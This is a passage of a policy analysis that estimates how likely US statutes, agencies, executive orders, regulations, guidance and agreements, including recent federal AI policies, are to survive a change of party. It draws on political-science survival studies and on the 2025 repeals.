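| Programme changes or dies | 4.5% | 15 years | 80% | 64% | 41% |

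Lewis used a Cox model to see what made agencies more likely to be terminated. The hazard of termination rose by about 67% when the president was from a different party than the president who was in office when the agency was created. Unified government, in which one party holds the presidency and Congress, roughly doubled the hazard. Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action.

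A planner can turn the first of these ratios into yearly rates. Agencies faced a hostile president, meaning one of the other party, in about 46% of the years in the data. If the average yearly hazard was 3.8% and a hostile president raised it by 67%, the hazard was about 2.9% under a friendly president and 4.9% under a hostile one. At those rates, 89% of agencies would survive a four-year term under a friendly president and 82% under a hostile one. This calculation ignores everything else in the model, but it gives a reasonable idea of the scale.

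Agencies were most at risk of termination when one party had created them under unified control and the other party later gained unified control. Lewis estimated that such agencies were about 20% less likely to survive ten years and 25% less likely to survive thirty. Lewis also reported a 236% rise in the hazard, which looks too low. Because effects in a Cox model multiply, the published coefficients imply a hazard nearly five times that under divided government with no change of party since the agency's creation.

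Lewis found that the president's party matters, while Berry and colleagues found that it doesn't, at least once they took congressional seats into account. The two results are probably compatible. Presidents have often been able to reorganise the executive branch without Congress, and many agencies in Lewis's data began by executive action, whereas a programme normally depends on Congress for its legal authority and its money. Lewis also measured change in the House by whether the majority had flipped, which misses large swings that leave the same party in charge. This suggests that a screen should use forecasts of congressional seats for funded programmes, and forecasts of both congressional seats and the presidency for agencies.

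In either case the hazard can change at each election. If a policy spends some years under a friendly government and some under a hostile one, its chance of survival is:

S = e^−(friendly hazard × friendly years + hostile hazard × hostile years)

An agency that starts in early 2027 and has two friendly years followed by three hostile ones has an 81% chance of lasting until early 2032 (e^−(0.029 × 2 + 0.049 × 3) ≈ 0.81).

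### Repealing and amending laws

Congress rarely repeals a major law outright. Birkhead and Ragusa (2015), in *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, searched newspapers and reference works and found 89 major repeals between 1877 and 2012, about 1.3 per two-year Congress. We can't calculate a hazard rate from this count without knowing how many major laws were in force, but Congress clearly passes many more laws than it repeals.

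Ragusa argues in *Undoing Past Policies* that repeals are hard to pass partly because they leave little room for bargaining. Lawmakers writing a new bill can adjust it and trade favours until they have a majority, but a repeal offers only a choice between the law and whatever came before it. Laws also create groups that benefit from them and will fight to keep them. The party that passed the law has a reputation to protect, and American institutions favour whichever side wants to block a change. Ragusa and Birkhead compared different types of bill over 60 years and found that repeals were the least likely to pass either chamber.

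One-party control of the government only weakly predicted repeal. Repeal depended more on whether the majority party was cohesive, with few internal factions, and had newly won Congress after a long time out of power. *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?*, LegBranch's summary of the research, reports that in the model, a one-standard-deviation increase in cohesion raised the probability of repeal by 208% for the Republicans who took Congress in 1995 after decades in the minority. More cohesion made no difference for a majority that had controlled both chambers throughout the previous decade.

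By this account, the Congress that meets in January 2027 is unlikely to repeal much. The Democrats held the House until 2023 and the Senate until 2025, so they hardly count as newly ascendant, and a Republican president can veto their bills.

Ragusa adds that repeals are most likely within ten years of a law's passage, after which the probability drops sharply. A law passed in early 2027 would therefore be most vulnerable to repeal until early 2037, a period that includes the presidential elections of 2028, 2032 and 2036. The chance that the presidency changes party in at least one of the first two is about 92%. If AGI arrives within five years, the law will still be in this period.

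Laws can still be repealed after those ten years. Ragusa's examples of what a cohesive new majority can do all date from between 1995 and 1999. They are the repeals of the Glass-Steagall banking rules and the main cash welfare programme, both from the 1930s, and of the national speed limit, from 1974.

The Affordable Care Act (ACA), Barack Obama's health insurance law of 2010, is the best-known case of a law surviving attempts to repeal it. Ragusa and Birkhead's *Congress in Reverse* counts more than fifty symbolic votes against it before Republicans held the presidency and both chambers in 2017. The Republicans then failed to repeal most of it, though they cut the penalty for going without insurance to zero. Ragusa thinks the law was harder to attack by 2025 because six more states, most of them Republican, had used it to expand Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low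 incomes. That year's budget law left the ACA in place but added a work requirement for many adults covered by the expansion.

In *Intensity, Geography, and Time*, Mayhew and Yan (2025) compare the ACA with Prohibition and with a clause of the 1947 Taft–Hartley Act that lets states restrict union membership rules. Opponents campaigned for years against all three. Prohibition was repealed after 14 years, even though a constitutional amendment protected it. The Taft–Hartley clause is still in force, though Democratic platforms called for the repeal of all or part of the act nine times between 1948 and 1980. Mayhew and Yan conclude that an act of Congress "can be just a first draft", and that states and voters do much of the rewriting. These were three of the fiercest disputes in modern American politics, so they are weak evidence about ordinary laws, but licensing or halting AI development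 could easily become as contentious.

Congress amends laws far more often than it repeals them. In *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, Maltzman and Shipan (2008) found that Congress amended laws passed by diverse coalitions sooner than laws passed by strong, unified ones. They argue that a unified coalition is better able to entrench what it wants. In a later project report, on the grants database Grantome, they found that laws passed under divided government were also amended sooner. Any AI statute enacted in 2027 or 2028 will be passed under divided government.

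An amendment can strengthen a law as well as weaken it, so this is not evidence that bipartisan laws fail sooner. Frequent amendment might be good for AI laws, which could be out of date within a year or two. Maltzman and Shipan note that people who expect a law to change or disappear have less reason to spend money on complying with it. An AI law that people expect to change or disappear could therefore lose some of its effect while its text is unchanged.

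### A forecast tested: the CHIPS and Inflation Reduction Acts

In early 2025, just after Republicans had won the presidency and both chambers of Congress, Ragusa used this research to forecast whether two laws from 2022, both obvious targets for repeal, would survive the 2025–26 Congress. The CHIPS and Science Act subsidised semiconductor factories in the United States, and the Inflation Reduction Act (IRA) subsidised clean energy, mainly through tax credits. Ragusa thought both had a good chance of surviving. Powerful companies stood to lose billions, the subsidies divided Republicans among themselves, and much of the money went to Republican districts. Eighteen House Republicans had already signed a letter asking their leader not to repeal the energy credits prematurely.

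The forecast was right about CHIPS. Donald Trump called for its repeal in March 2025, but Senate Republicans who had voted for it resisted (The Washington Times, 2025). Ragusa had written that virtually all Republicans opposed both laws in 2022, but 17 Republican senators voted for CHIPS (The Texas Tribune, 2025). One of them, John Cornyn of Texas, told the Tribune that repeal was unlikely. Congress then raised the law's tax credit for new chip factories from 25% to 35%.

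The IRA did much worse. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the budget law that Trump signed on 4 July 2025, ended or cut many of the IRA's main subsidies. The Congressional Research Service's two-part analysis for members of Congress, *IRA Tax Credit Repeal in the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* (2025), sets out the changes.

| IRA subsidy | What the 2025 law did |
|---|---|
| Electric vehicles (three credits) | Ended for vehicles acquired after September 2025 |
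| Home solar panels and energy efficiency | Ended after December 2025 |
| New wind and solar power | Restricted to projects that start construction before 5 July 2026 or produce power before 2028 |
| Clean hydrogen | Moved the deadline for starting construction from the end of 2032 to the end of 2027 |
| Making clean energy parts | Cut the expected cost by about half |
| Existing nuclear plants | Kept, with limits on foreign involvement |
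| Carbon capture | Kept, and raised by about 40% for carbon that companies reuse |
| Clean fuels | Extended by two years, with a lower maximum for aviation fuel |

Ending the three electric vehicle credits alone saves the government about $190 billion over nine years, according to Congressional Research Service figures. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, says the law ends or sharply cuts nearly every energy credit in the IRA. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Congress's "One Big Beautiful Bill" Will Shrink Renewable Energy Investments* (2025) notes that nuclear and geothermal energy kept many of their incentives. Both descriptions are fair. Ragusa was right that Congress would not repeal the whole IRA, but anyone who had relied on the forecast to plan a solar farm or an electric car factory would have been badly misled.

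The research behind the forecast also gave some reasons to doubt it. Ragusa and Birkhead had found that tax laws are among the most likely to be repealed, and the IRA was less than three years old. It had also passed with no Republican votes, through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve budget measures by a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. Republicans used the same procedure to undo it. Reconciliation covers only taxes, spending and debt, so a narrow majority could use it to cut off an AI testing body's funding, but not normally to repeal a licensing requirement.

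The seat-loss result from Berry and colleagues would not have helped a planner foresee the risk to the IRA. Democrats held 220 House seats when they passed the law and 215 in early 2025, a loss of about one percentage point, and their share of the Senate fell by three points. Under that result, losses this small imply only slightly more risk, yet they were enough for Democrats to lose control of both chambers. For much of the period that Berry and colleagues studied, Democrats had large House majorities and often kept control after a ten-point loss. When majorities are as narrow as those of the early 2020s, a planner should probably give more weight to which party has control than to how many seats have moved.

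The two laws also fit poorly with Maltzman and Shipan's finding, since the one with support from both parties did better than the one passed by a single party. But these are only two laws, and CHIPS was also helped by its appeal to Republicans worried about China and national security. AI policies could resemble either law. Some Republicans might see a testing body as a security measure, while others might see licensing as a Democratic burden on business.

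The CHIPS Act survived, but its effects have changed. The Trump administration took an ownership stake in the chipmaker Intel in return for money that the law had provided as grants. The Washington Examiner's *Why the CHIPS Act fell short of its strategic promise* reports unease among some Republicans about this. No other recipient had announced changes to its award by July 2026, according to Legis1, which tracks Congress.

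Much of CHIPS was also temporary from the start. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* notes that 2026 was the last fiscal year of funding for the act's factory subsidies, and that the 35% credit is only for factories that begin construction before 31 December 2026. Leddy reported for the tax news service Checkpoint that leaders of the Senate Finance Committee have called for extending the credit. If it is not extended, it will close to new projects without a vote to repeal it.

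An average hazard is a poor measure of risk for a policy with an expiry date, because the risk is low for years and then jumps. A better method is to multiply the chance that the policy lasts until its expiry date by the chance that it is then renewed. If an AI testing programme has a 95% chance of lasting five years and then a 60% chance of renewal, its chance of continuing into a sixth year is 57%. Using the 1% annual hazard throughout would give 94%.

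## How long executive orders, regulations and agency actions last

Most executive orders survive when the White House changes party, even though a president can cancel a predecessor's order without asking Congress. Lowande and Poznansky, in *Executive Action that Lasts*, followed the nearly 6,500 orders that presidents signed between 1937 and January 2021. They found that, excluding ceremonial orders such as those that create medals, 74% had never been revoked by any president.

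That average is a poor guide to orders that the parties fight over, and AI orders could easily be among them. Other instruments, such as regulations and voluntary agreements, end in different ways, and several of them have no survival data.

### How often presidents revoke orders

*To Revoke or Not Revoke* (Thrower 2017) used survival analysis on executive orders from 1937 to 2013 and found that an order's lifespan depended partly on the politics when it was signed and partly on what came later. Orders signed while the president was in conflict with Congress lasted longer, which Thrower, in *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy*, attributes to higher quality and wider agreement.

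Lowande and Poznansky corrected some errors in Thrower's data, added the years up to 2021 and asked a simpler question: how likely is it that an order will be revoked in the next full presidential term? The average was 11%. The chance was:

- about 4.5 percentage points higher if the next president came from the other party
- about 3 points higher if the president had signed the order under unified government
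- about 6.6 points lower if the order did something hard to undo, such as selling land

Adding the first two effects to the average gives 18.5%. This is slightly too high, because the average already includes many orders that faced a hostile president, but even at that rate more than 80% of orders would still be in place after the next term.

Lowande and Poznansky had good reason to prefer the simpler question. When they reran Thrower's survival models on the corrected data, they could make the effect of each main political factor positive, negative or statistically insignificant by changing the control variables. The effect of disagreement between the two presidents was the least sensitive to these changes. Part of the problem is that presidents revoke orders in batches, while the models treat each revocation as a separate event. In 1986 Ronald Reagan revoked more than 360 orders at once,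 about 23% of all the revocations in the original data, and the White House described them as obsolete or inactive. Planners should therefore be wary of hazard ratios for executive orders and use the chance of revocation per term instead.

Totals also vary with what researchers count. Good Authority's *Trump pledged to reverse Obama's executive orders* (2017) found that later presidents had reversed only 12% of the 4,244 orders signed from Harry Truman to Barack Obama. That count must leave out Reagan's mass cancellation, since no president in it has more than 64 reversals. *Between Two Fires*, a manuscript on how presidents change earlier orders, reports that 31% of orders from 1949 to 2013 were revoked. It also counts amendments, which affected 21% of orders, but fewer than 1% of those amendments essentially rewrote the order.

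### Why the average misleads

If each order had an 11% chance of being revoked in each term, the share surviving n terms would be 0.89ⁿ. That share falls to 50% after about six terms, so the half-life would be about 24 years.

This is too short for a typical order. Roughly 2,000 of the orders in the data set were issued before Truman took office in 1945. At 11% a term, presidents would have revoked almost 1,800 of them by 2021, but the whole data set contains only about 1,600 revocations. The risk of revocation must therefore fall as an order ages, probably because nobody has any reason to cancel most of the orders that remain after a few years.

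A half-life of 24 years is far too long for a contested order. Suppose that a fifth of orders are contested and have a 50% chance of revocation each term, while the rest are routine and have a 1.25% chance. The average is 11%, as in the real data, but the half-life of a contested order is one term. The split and the two revocation rates are invented, but Good Authority also suggests that most orders are routine and administrative. It offers this as the reason presidents reversed almost as many earlier orders a year when their own party had kept the White House (7.1) as after a change of party (7.8).

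Recent presidents have revoked far more. Donald Trump revoked 104 of Joe Biden's 162 orders (64%) within a year of returning to office, according to a count by The Washington Times (2026), which gives the share as 62%. Of the 42 orders Biden signed in his first 100 days, 21 were aimed directly at revoking Trump administration actions, according to the political encyclopedia Ballotpedia.

The change of party doesn't explain this by itself, because Trump also took over from a Democrat in 2017 but revoked only 11 of Obama's orders that year, about 4% of the total. A base rate for party control can't distinguish between these two transitions, so a planner also has to judge how determined the next president will be to undo the last one's work. If a Democrat takes office in 2029, there will be many orders to undo. By mid-December 2025, Trump had signed 221 in his second term, compared with Biden's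 162 in four years (Pew Research Center, 2025).

A 10 to 50% chance of survival seems reasonable for a contested order that faces a full term under a hostile president. Only 36% of Biden's orders, including routine ones, lasted a year. The upper end allows for a successor more like Trump in 2017.

### Outcomes that are hard to undo

Revoking an order changes the government's instructions, but it can't always reverse what officials have already done. Lowande and Poznansky therefore separate a policy, or what the government is supposed to do, from its outcome, or what happens. They classed an order as hard to undo if it directly released assets, staff or information that the government could not recover, physically moved or altered property, or assigned property or staff to a particular purpose. Presidents revoked 21% of these orders and 30% of the others.

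A change of party also seemed to matter less for the hard-to-undo orders, though the evidence for this is weak. The categories are approximate because researchers classified 63% of orders by searching for phrases in the titles and assumed that agencies had carried the orders out.

Orders that set up task forces, request recommendations or delegate authority usually count as easy to undo. An order telling agencies to write AI guidelines would probably count as easy to undo too, while an order handing over federal land for a secure computing centre would not. Durable orders made up most executive orders until the early 1950s but have made up only about one in five since the Reagan administration.

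An executive order's effects can outlast the order itself. In 2015 Obama recalled some kinds of surplus military equipment from local police, including tracked armoured vehicles and grenade launchers, and banned the distribution of .50-calibre weapons. Police forces gave up the recalled items within six months, and the Defense Department then destroyed much of the equipment. Trump revoked the order in 2017, but Lowande and Poznansky found no general increase in the equipment in circulation afterwards, and no police force received .50-calibre weapons.

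By contrast, Obama's order to close the Guantánamo Bay detention centre remained in force throughout his presidency, but the centre never closed. He signed it on his second day in office, when the centre held about 240 detainees, and set a one-year deadline. George W. Bush's administration had collected little evidence suitable for a trial, and courts might have thrown out evidence from coercive interrogations. Other countries were often reluctant to take detainees, and Congress objected to transfers. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) cites this as an example of an order that was not enough to achieve its aim.

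The surplus order thus had effective survival without formal survival, and the Guantánamo order had formal survival without ever being effective. A screen needs to allow for both possibilities:

chance that the effect lasts = F × E₁ + (1 − F) × E₂

F is the chance that the text survives, E₁ is the chance that the policy works if the text survives, and E₂ is the chance that the policy's effect continues if a president revokes the text. Suppose an order on AI guidelines and an order on a computing centre each have a 30% chance of formal survival. With an E₁ of 70% and an E₂ of 5%, the guidelines have about a 25% chance of effective survival. With an E₁ of 90% and an E₂ of 70%, the computing centre has a 76% chance. These inputs are invented, and a hostile government could keep the centre open but use it for something else. Still, the example shows why formal survival alone is a bad estimate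 of the in-force probability.

### Repealing a regulation

An agency that wants to repeal a final regulation normally has to issue another one. It must publish a proposal, invite comments, respond to the significant ones and then publish a final rule (Bowers and Sheffner, 2021, *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules*). If someone sues, the agency must give good reasons for the change, address earlier factual findings that conflict with it and consider people who relied on the old rule.

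New administrations usually withdraw final rules that have not yet been published in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, and can do so without public comment. After publication, even suspending a rule's effective date generally requires the full procedure, including public comment. Agencies can skip advance comment if they have "good cause", such as an emergency. Congress's audit office, the GAO, found in 2012 that agencies using this exception often asked for comments afterwards and frequently changed the rules in response.

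Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) reports a study by Public Citizen, an advocacy group, which found that economically significant rules took about 2.5 years from their first appearance on the regulatory agenda. At the Environmental Protection Agency, they took almost four. Repeals may be somewhat faster. American Action Forum, a policy institute, found that 16 deregulatory measures under Obama took 1.5 years on average, though one took 5.7. In Safety+Health's *Unmaking a rule*, a former workplace safety official says that repealing a standard takes almost as long as issuing one.

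If opponents of an AI licensing rule won the White House in 2028 and began repealing it in January 2029, it would stay on the books until mid-2030 or mid-2031, going by these averages. That could be long enough to matter if AI advances quickly. But the agency could stop enforcing the rule much sooner.

Courts can delay the repeal further or block it. Brookings' *Examining some of Trump's deregulation efforts* notes that opponents immediately challenged most of the first Trump administration's important deregulatory actions. Davis Noll (2021), in *Tired of Winning*, studied how that administration's agency actions fared in court. A summary in Bloomberg Law puts the administration's win rate at 23%, counting policies it withdrew after a challenge as losses. Earlier studies of other periods found that the government usually won about 64 to 81% of such cases.

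Even a careful repeal may come too late for the administration that wrote it to defend it. E&E News' *What Trump's dismal deregulatory record means for Biden* reported that many of the biggest rollbacks came only in the last year of Trump's first term, leaving the next administration to defend or, more likely, abandon them.

No study seems to have followed a full set of federal regulations over time in the way that Berry and colleagues followed programmes. A rough estimate is still possible by multiplying the steps:

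chance of repeal = chance of an attempt × chance of finishing in time × chance of winning in court

If a hostile administration is certain to try to repeal a rule and has an 80% chance of finishing within its term, the rule has a 44% chance of surviving if the administration wins 70% of its cases, and an 82% chance if it wins only 23%. The 80% is a guess. The win rates cover many kinds of agency action, including mistakes that a more experienced administration would avoid, and come only from disputes that reached court or drew a lawsuit. A reasonable range for a contested rule's chance of survival is therefore about 45 to 80%, with the lower half more likely if the new officials are competent.

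### The Congressional Review Act

Congress can repeal recent rules much faster under the Congressional Review Act of 1996. If it acts within about 60 legislative days, it can overturn a rule by simple majority in both chambers, with no need for 60 votes in the Senate. The president must sign the resolution, and the agency cannot later issue substantially the same rule without new legislation.

Presidents rarely agree to overturn their own agencies' rules, so the Congressional Review Act matters most just after a change of party. Rules that reach Congress near the end of one session get a new review period in the next. The cut-off for this second review usually falls in the summer, and the Congressional Research Service's *August 19, 2025, Is Estimated to Be the Beginning* explains how to calculate it. An agency that wants a rule to survive a hostile new government should therefore finish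 it before the summer of the election year.

Congress can repeal rules very quickly under the Congressional Review Act. The 15 repeals from 2017 that the Center for Progressive Reform looked at took 48 days on average, and one took 12. Congress had used the Act to repeal 20 rules before 2025, according to Ballotpedia's *Federal agency rules repealed under the Congressional Review Act*. It overturned another 22 agency actions in 2025. Trump has signed 38 of the 42 resolutions (Ballotpedia, 2025).

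These numbers are small compared with the thousands of rules that agencies issue, but the risk to a contested rule can't be estimated from them without knowing how many such rules were exposed. A planner should probably assume that a late rule the new government strongly opposes has survival odds closer to those of a contested executive order.

In 2025 Congress also extended the Act to actions that nobody had previously treated as rules. The Regulatory Review's *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025* (2026) describes how Republicans targeted three EPA waivers that let California set stricter vehicle emissions standards. Biden's EPA, which had granted one of them in 2023, had not submitted the waivers to Congress because it did not consider them rules. The GAO and the Senate parliamentarian agreed that they were not rules, but the Trump administration submitted them anyway,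 and Congress overturned all three. E&E News' *How Republicans supercharged a Clinton rule-busting law* reports that the administration submitted other Biden-era actions so that Congress could overturn them too.

The review period under the Congressional Review Act depends on when Congress receives an action, so Congress may now be able to repeal old actions that agencies never submitted, possibly including AI guidance. An agency might reduce this risk by submitting such documents while a president who supports them can still veto a repeal. This strategy is inferred from how the Act works and may not protect every kind of action.

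A party needs the presidency and both chambers to make full use of the Act. Democrats have a 48% chance of holding all three in 2029, according to the Kalshi odds mentioned earlier. Until then, Trump can veto any attempt by Congress to overturn the administration's rules.

### Guidance, money and staff

Guidance tells people how an agency interprets the law or plans to use its powers. Bowers and Sheffner explain that such interpretive rules do not need public comment, so a new agency head can often replace them within days. Nobody seems to have calculated survival rates for guidance, partly because agencies publish it in so many forms.

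Some guidance has lasted surprisingly well. The Obama administration used guidance to create Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals, which protects some immigrants who came to the country as children from deportation. Trump tried to end the programme, but in 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that his administration had not properly considered the people who relied on it. AI guidance might gain similar protection if companies had spent heavily to comply with it, but few would object to losing guidance that mainly added to their costs.

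Congress usually decides funding each year. A president cannot use an executive order to spend money that Congress has not provided, and Congress can forbid an agency to spend money on writing or carrying out a rule. If an AI testing office has a 95% chance each year of getting enough money, it has an 81% chance of getting enough in all four years of a presidential term (0.95⁴). The 95% is only an example, because Berry and colleagues do not report how often a budget falls too low for a programme to do its job.

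An office can lose its staff faster than its funding. One of Biden's first orders revoked Trump's orders on reducing regulation and abolished the posts and task forces they had created. A later president can create such posts again, but specialists who have left for other jobs may not come back. To measure whether an office that tests advanced AI systems has effectively survived, a planner could track its number of qualified staff alongside its legal status and budget.

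### International and voluntary agreements

The data on international agreements are better. Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* covers 7,966 American agreements listed as in force at some point between 1982 and 2012. About 5% were treaties, which need the support of two-thirds of the Senate. The rest were executive agreements, which presidents can make with the approval of simple majorities in Congress or, in some areas, on their own authority.

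Over the whole period, a typical treaty had about a 14% chance of ending, compared with about 40% for a typical executive agreement. Nyarko also gives cumulative hazards of 0.15 for treaties and 0.5 for executive agreements, which convert to probabilities as 1 − e^(−hazard), so a hazard of 0.5 is a probability of about 39%. Spread over 30 years, those hazards come to about 0.5% a year for treaties and 1.7% for executive agreements. At those rates, about 98% of treaties and 94% of executive agreements would survive a four-year term.

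The agreements that ended had lasted 7.3 years on average, but this is a poor estimate of how long an agreement will last, because 80% were still in force when the data ended.

Nyarko argues that treaties last longer because winning over the Senate is hard, so presidents try only when they are strongly committed. The difference in durability remained after accounting for the subject, the other country and the president. It was also slightly larger when presidents had less support in the Senate, which is consistent with this argument, though Nyarko calls this evidence preliminary. Still, presidents may choose treaties for promises that they already expect to last, in which case turning an AI agreement into a treaty would not make it as durable as the average treaty. The data also measure formal survival, so an agreement that a country has ignored for years still counts as surviving if the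 State Department keeps it on the list.

Many newer international agreements are not binding. Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway argue in *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (2022) that these increasingly overshadow both treaties and executive agreements. Nonbinding agreements have no standard procedure for ending, and one side can simply stop cooperating. The same is true of voluntary agreements between governments and AI companies. Survival data do not seem to exist for either kind, so a planner has to consider what each side gains from continuing. For example, a company might keep giving a government access to its models because it wants public contracts, even if the new president has no interest in the original agreement.

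### Policies that switch on and off

Survival analysis normally treats the end of a policy as permanent, but some policies are ended and restored repeatedly. The Mexico City policy, which Reagan announced in 1984, denies American aid money to foreign organisations that provide or promote abortion. Every time the presidency has changed party since then, the new president has reversed the policy, with Democrats rescinding it in 1993, 2009 and 2021 and Republicans restoring it in 2001, 2017 and 2025.

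*The Mexico City Policy* (2017), a guide that the health research organisation KFF still updates, reports that the policy has been in effect for 23 of the past 42 years. A survival curve that stopped at the first revocation would record a lifespan of about eight years and omit the years the policy was in effect after being reinstated.

For such a policy, it is more useful to estimate how much of the time it is in force. Let the adoption rate be the chance per year that a president switches it on when it is off, and the revocation rate the chance per year that a president switches it off when it is on. In the long run, the two kinds of switch must balance:

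share of time off × adoption rate = share of time on × revocation rate

Since the two shares add up to 1, this gives:

long-run share of time in force = adoption rate / (adoption rate + revocation rate)

Presidents adopted the Mexico City policy three times in the about 20 years it was off, a rate of 0.15 a year, and revoked it three times in the about 21.5 years it was on, a rate of 0.14. The formula therefore puts the policy in force 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.14), or 52%, of the time. KFF's count comes to 55%, mainly because it includes a year near the end of Bill Clinton's presidency when Congress imposed a version of the policy by law. Both figures come from the same history, so their close match doesn't test the formula.

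An AI policy may be in force for more or less than half the time, depending on how often it is adopted and revoked. If a testing requirement had a 40% chance of being adopted in each term when it was not in force, and a 20% chance of being revoked in each term when it was, it would be in force about two-thirds of the time in the long run. These rates could differ because one party cares much more about the requirement than the other, or because keeping a policy is easier than creating one.

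The long-run share is most useful when the danger could arrive at almost any time over several decades. For nearer dates, a planner should start with who is in office and the odds for the next election. The Mexico City policy is now in force, and it has been reversed after all six changes of party in the White House since it began. Laplace's rule turns that record into an 88% chance of reversal at the next change. With a 58% chance that the Democrats win in 2028, the chance that a Democratic president rescinds the policy in 2029 is about 51%.

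A policy that returns may also differ from the original. When Trump restored the Mexico City policy in 2017, he extended it from family planning money to about $7.3 billion of health aid. The latest version could apply to almost $40 billion of foreign aid and also restricts work on diversity and gender. Trump restored the basic policy in January 2025, but his administration took another year to set out the details of the expansion. It issued them as final rules, so a successor may need more than a memorandum to undo the expansion.

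Delays like this would matter more for an AI testing body that had to hire experts and build secure facilities each time it was restored. If it alternated between eight years in force and eight years suspended, it would be in force half the time. If it needed two years to get going after each return, it would work properly for only six years in every 16, or 38% of the time.

Several other policies have followed a similar pattern. In 1992 George H. W. Bush required federal contractors to tell workers that they did not have to join a union. Clinton reversed this in 1993, George W. Bush reversed Clinton in 2001, and Obama reversed Bush in 2009. All three reversals came within about a month of the new president taking office. Rules on secrecy have also changed back and forth since the 1970s. All these policies were easy to change by executive action and divided the parties for decades. Many AI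 policies are also easy to change this way, but it is too early to know whether they will divide the parties for as long.

### Survival estimates by instrument

The table gives the chance that each instrument survives a four-year term under a president of the other party. The ranges for treaties and executive agreements are averages over all presidents, because Nyarko's figures do not separate friendly from hostile ones. All estimates cover only formal survival.

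| Instrument | Evidence | Defensible survival range | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme created by statute | Berry and colleagues' 2,059 programmes | 92–96% | Falls to about 83% if restructuring counts as an end |
| Agency | Lewis's 426 agencies | About 80% | Counts many reorganisations as deaths |
| Routine executive order | Lowande and Poznansky | 80–90% | Mixes in some contested orders |
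| Contested executive order | The Washington Times and the 2017 transition | 10–50% | Mostly judgement, from two very different transitions |
| Contested regulation, finished early | Repeal times and court win rates | 45–80% | Relies on a guess about finishing in time |
| Contested regulation, finished late | Counts of repeals under the Congressional Review Act | 10–50% if one hostile party controls everything | No count of the contested rules at risk |
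| Guidance | No survival data | 10–50% if the new president opposes it | Borrowed from contested orders |
| Annual funding or staffing | No rate for serious cuts | Test 50–95% | Depends on Congress and on each year's budget |
| Treaty | Nyarko | About 98% | Presidents may reserve treaties for lasting promises |
| Executive agreement | Nyarko | About 94% | Covers many routine agreements |
| Voluntary or nonbinding agreement | No survival data | Test 10–90% | Either side can quietly stop cooperating |

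## What happened to US AI policies after the presidency changed party

Two presidents, Joe Biden in January 2021 and Donald Trump in January 2025, have inherited AI policies from the other party. Biden formally kept all four of the main policies that Trump left. Trump ended four of the eight main policies that Biden left in force, three of them within three months.

These totals are misleading on their own because some policies that stayed in effect did very little, and some that Trump ended came back under new names with most of their content intact.

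### The inherited policies

The table covers 13 federal policies, including a proposed regulation that never took effect. The "text" column shows formal survival and the "function" column shows effective survival. For the first four policies, which Biden inherited, both columns cover his whole term. For the other nine, they cover only the first year of Trump's second term, to January 2026, so those policies have had less time to end.

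| Policy | Issued | Instrument | Text | Function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's order on AI leadership (13859) | February 2019 | Executive order | Kept | Partly: research stayed a priority, but few agencies planned how to regulate AI |
| Budget office memo on regulating AI (M-21-06) | November 2020 | Guidance | Kept | Little: most agencies ignored it |
| Trump's order on agencies' own use of AI (13960) | December 2020 | Executive order | Kept | Mostly: agencies had listed more than 1,700 uses by the end of 2024 |
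| National AI Initiative Act | January 2021 | Statute | Kept | Mostly: research institutes and an advisory committee |
| Export controls on advanced chips | October 2022 | Regulation | Kept, with amendments | Partly: Trump allowed some stronger chips to go to China |
| NIST risk framework | January 2023 | Voluntary guidance | Kept | Mostly: companies could still use it, though Trump's officials wanted revisions |
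| Biden's main order on AI (14110) | October 2023 | Executive order | Revoked January 2025 | Partly: see the next table |
| AI Safety Institute | November 2023 | Agency | Renamed June 2025 | Mostly: it kept testing models |
| Budget office memo on agency use (M-24-10) | March 2024 | Guidance | Replaced April 2025 | Mostly: the new memo kept the main safeguards |
| Reporting rule for large training runs | September 2024 | Proposed regulation | Never final | None |
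| Budget office memo on buying AI (M-24-18) | September 2024 | Guidance | Replaced April 2025 | Partly: the new memo was shorter and less demanding |
| Biden's order on AI infrastructure (14141) | January 2025 | Executive order | Revoked July 2025 | Partly: the government still offered federal land for data centres |
| AI Diffusion Rule | January 2025 | Regulation | Not formally repealed | None: the Commerce Department stopped enforcement before it began |

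Trump's 2019 order shows how a policy can go unimplemented without anyone revoking it. The order and the 2020 memo that followed it required agencies to publish plans setting out their powers to regulate AI. The plans were due in May 2021, four months into Biden's term. Lawrence, Cui and Ho, researchers at Stanford University, found in late 2022 that 88% of the agencies they examined had not published one.

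The National AI Initiative Act has a stronger legal basis. It became law on 1 January 2021 as part of a defence bill, when Congress overrode a veto by Trump that was unrelated to AI. The initiative it created expires at the start of 2031, so a screen with a 20-year timeline should include the chance that Congress renews it.

The Act also required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write its risk framework, a voluntary guide to finding and managing the harms an AI system might cause. That requirement may have helped the framework survive, as may its use by states. Hyperdimensional's *AI Safety Under Republican Leadership*, an essay written just after the 2024 election, criticises the framework as far too broad but notes that several state bills and laws refer to it, sometimes as a minimum standard. Withdrawing the framework would therefore disrupt rules that the federal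 government does not control.

Statutes also help explain why the budget office replaced Biden's memo on agency use of AI instead of just cancelling it. Two laws, from 2020 and 2022, require the office to give agencies guidance on using AI. Trump's version kept the chief AI officers, the public lists of AI uses, and the tests and impact assessments for high-impact systems, but dropped much of the material on discrimination. The legal duty did not prevent delay, though. Biden's budget office issued the guidance required by the 2020 law two and a half years after its September 2021 deadline.

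The AI Diffusion Rule did much worse, despite being a final regulation. It set worldwide limits on exports of advanced chips and of the weights of some AI models (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). Companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. More than a year later, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, still described the rule as subject to a non-enforcement policy.

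The slow repeal procedure that normally protects regulations therefore did not protect this one. Nobody had a strong reason to sue, because the companies it restricted welcomed its end. The same could happen to a licensing requirement for AI developers. Court win rates may be a poor guide for a rule whose supporters would struggle to show that non-enforcement had harmed them.

### Biden's order, provision by provision

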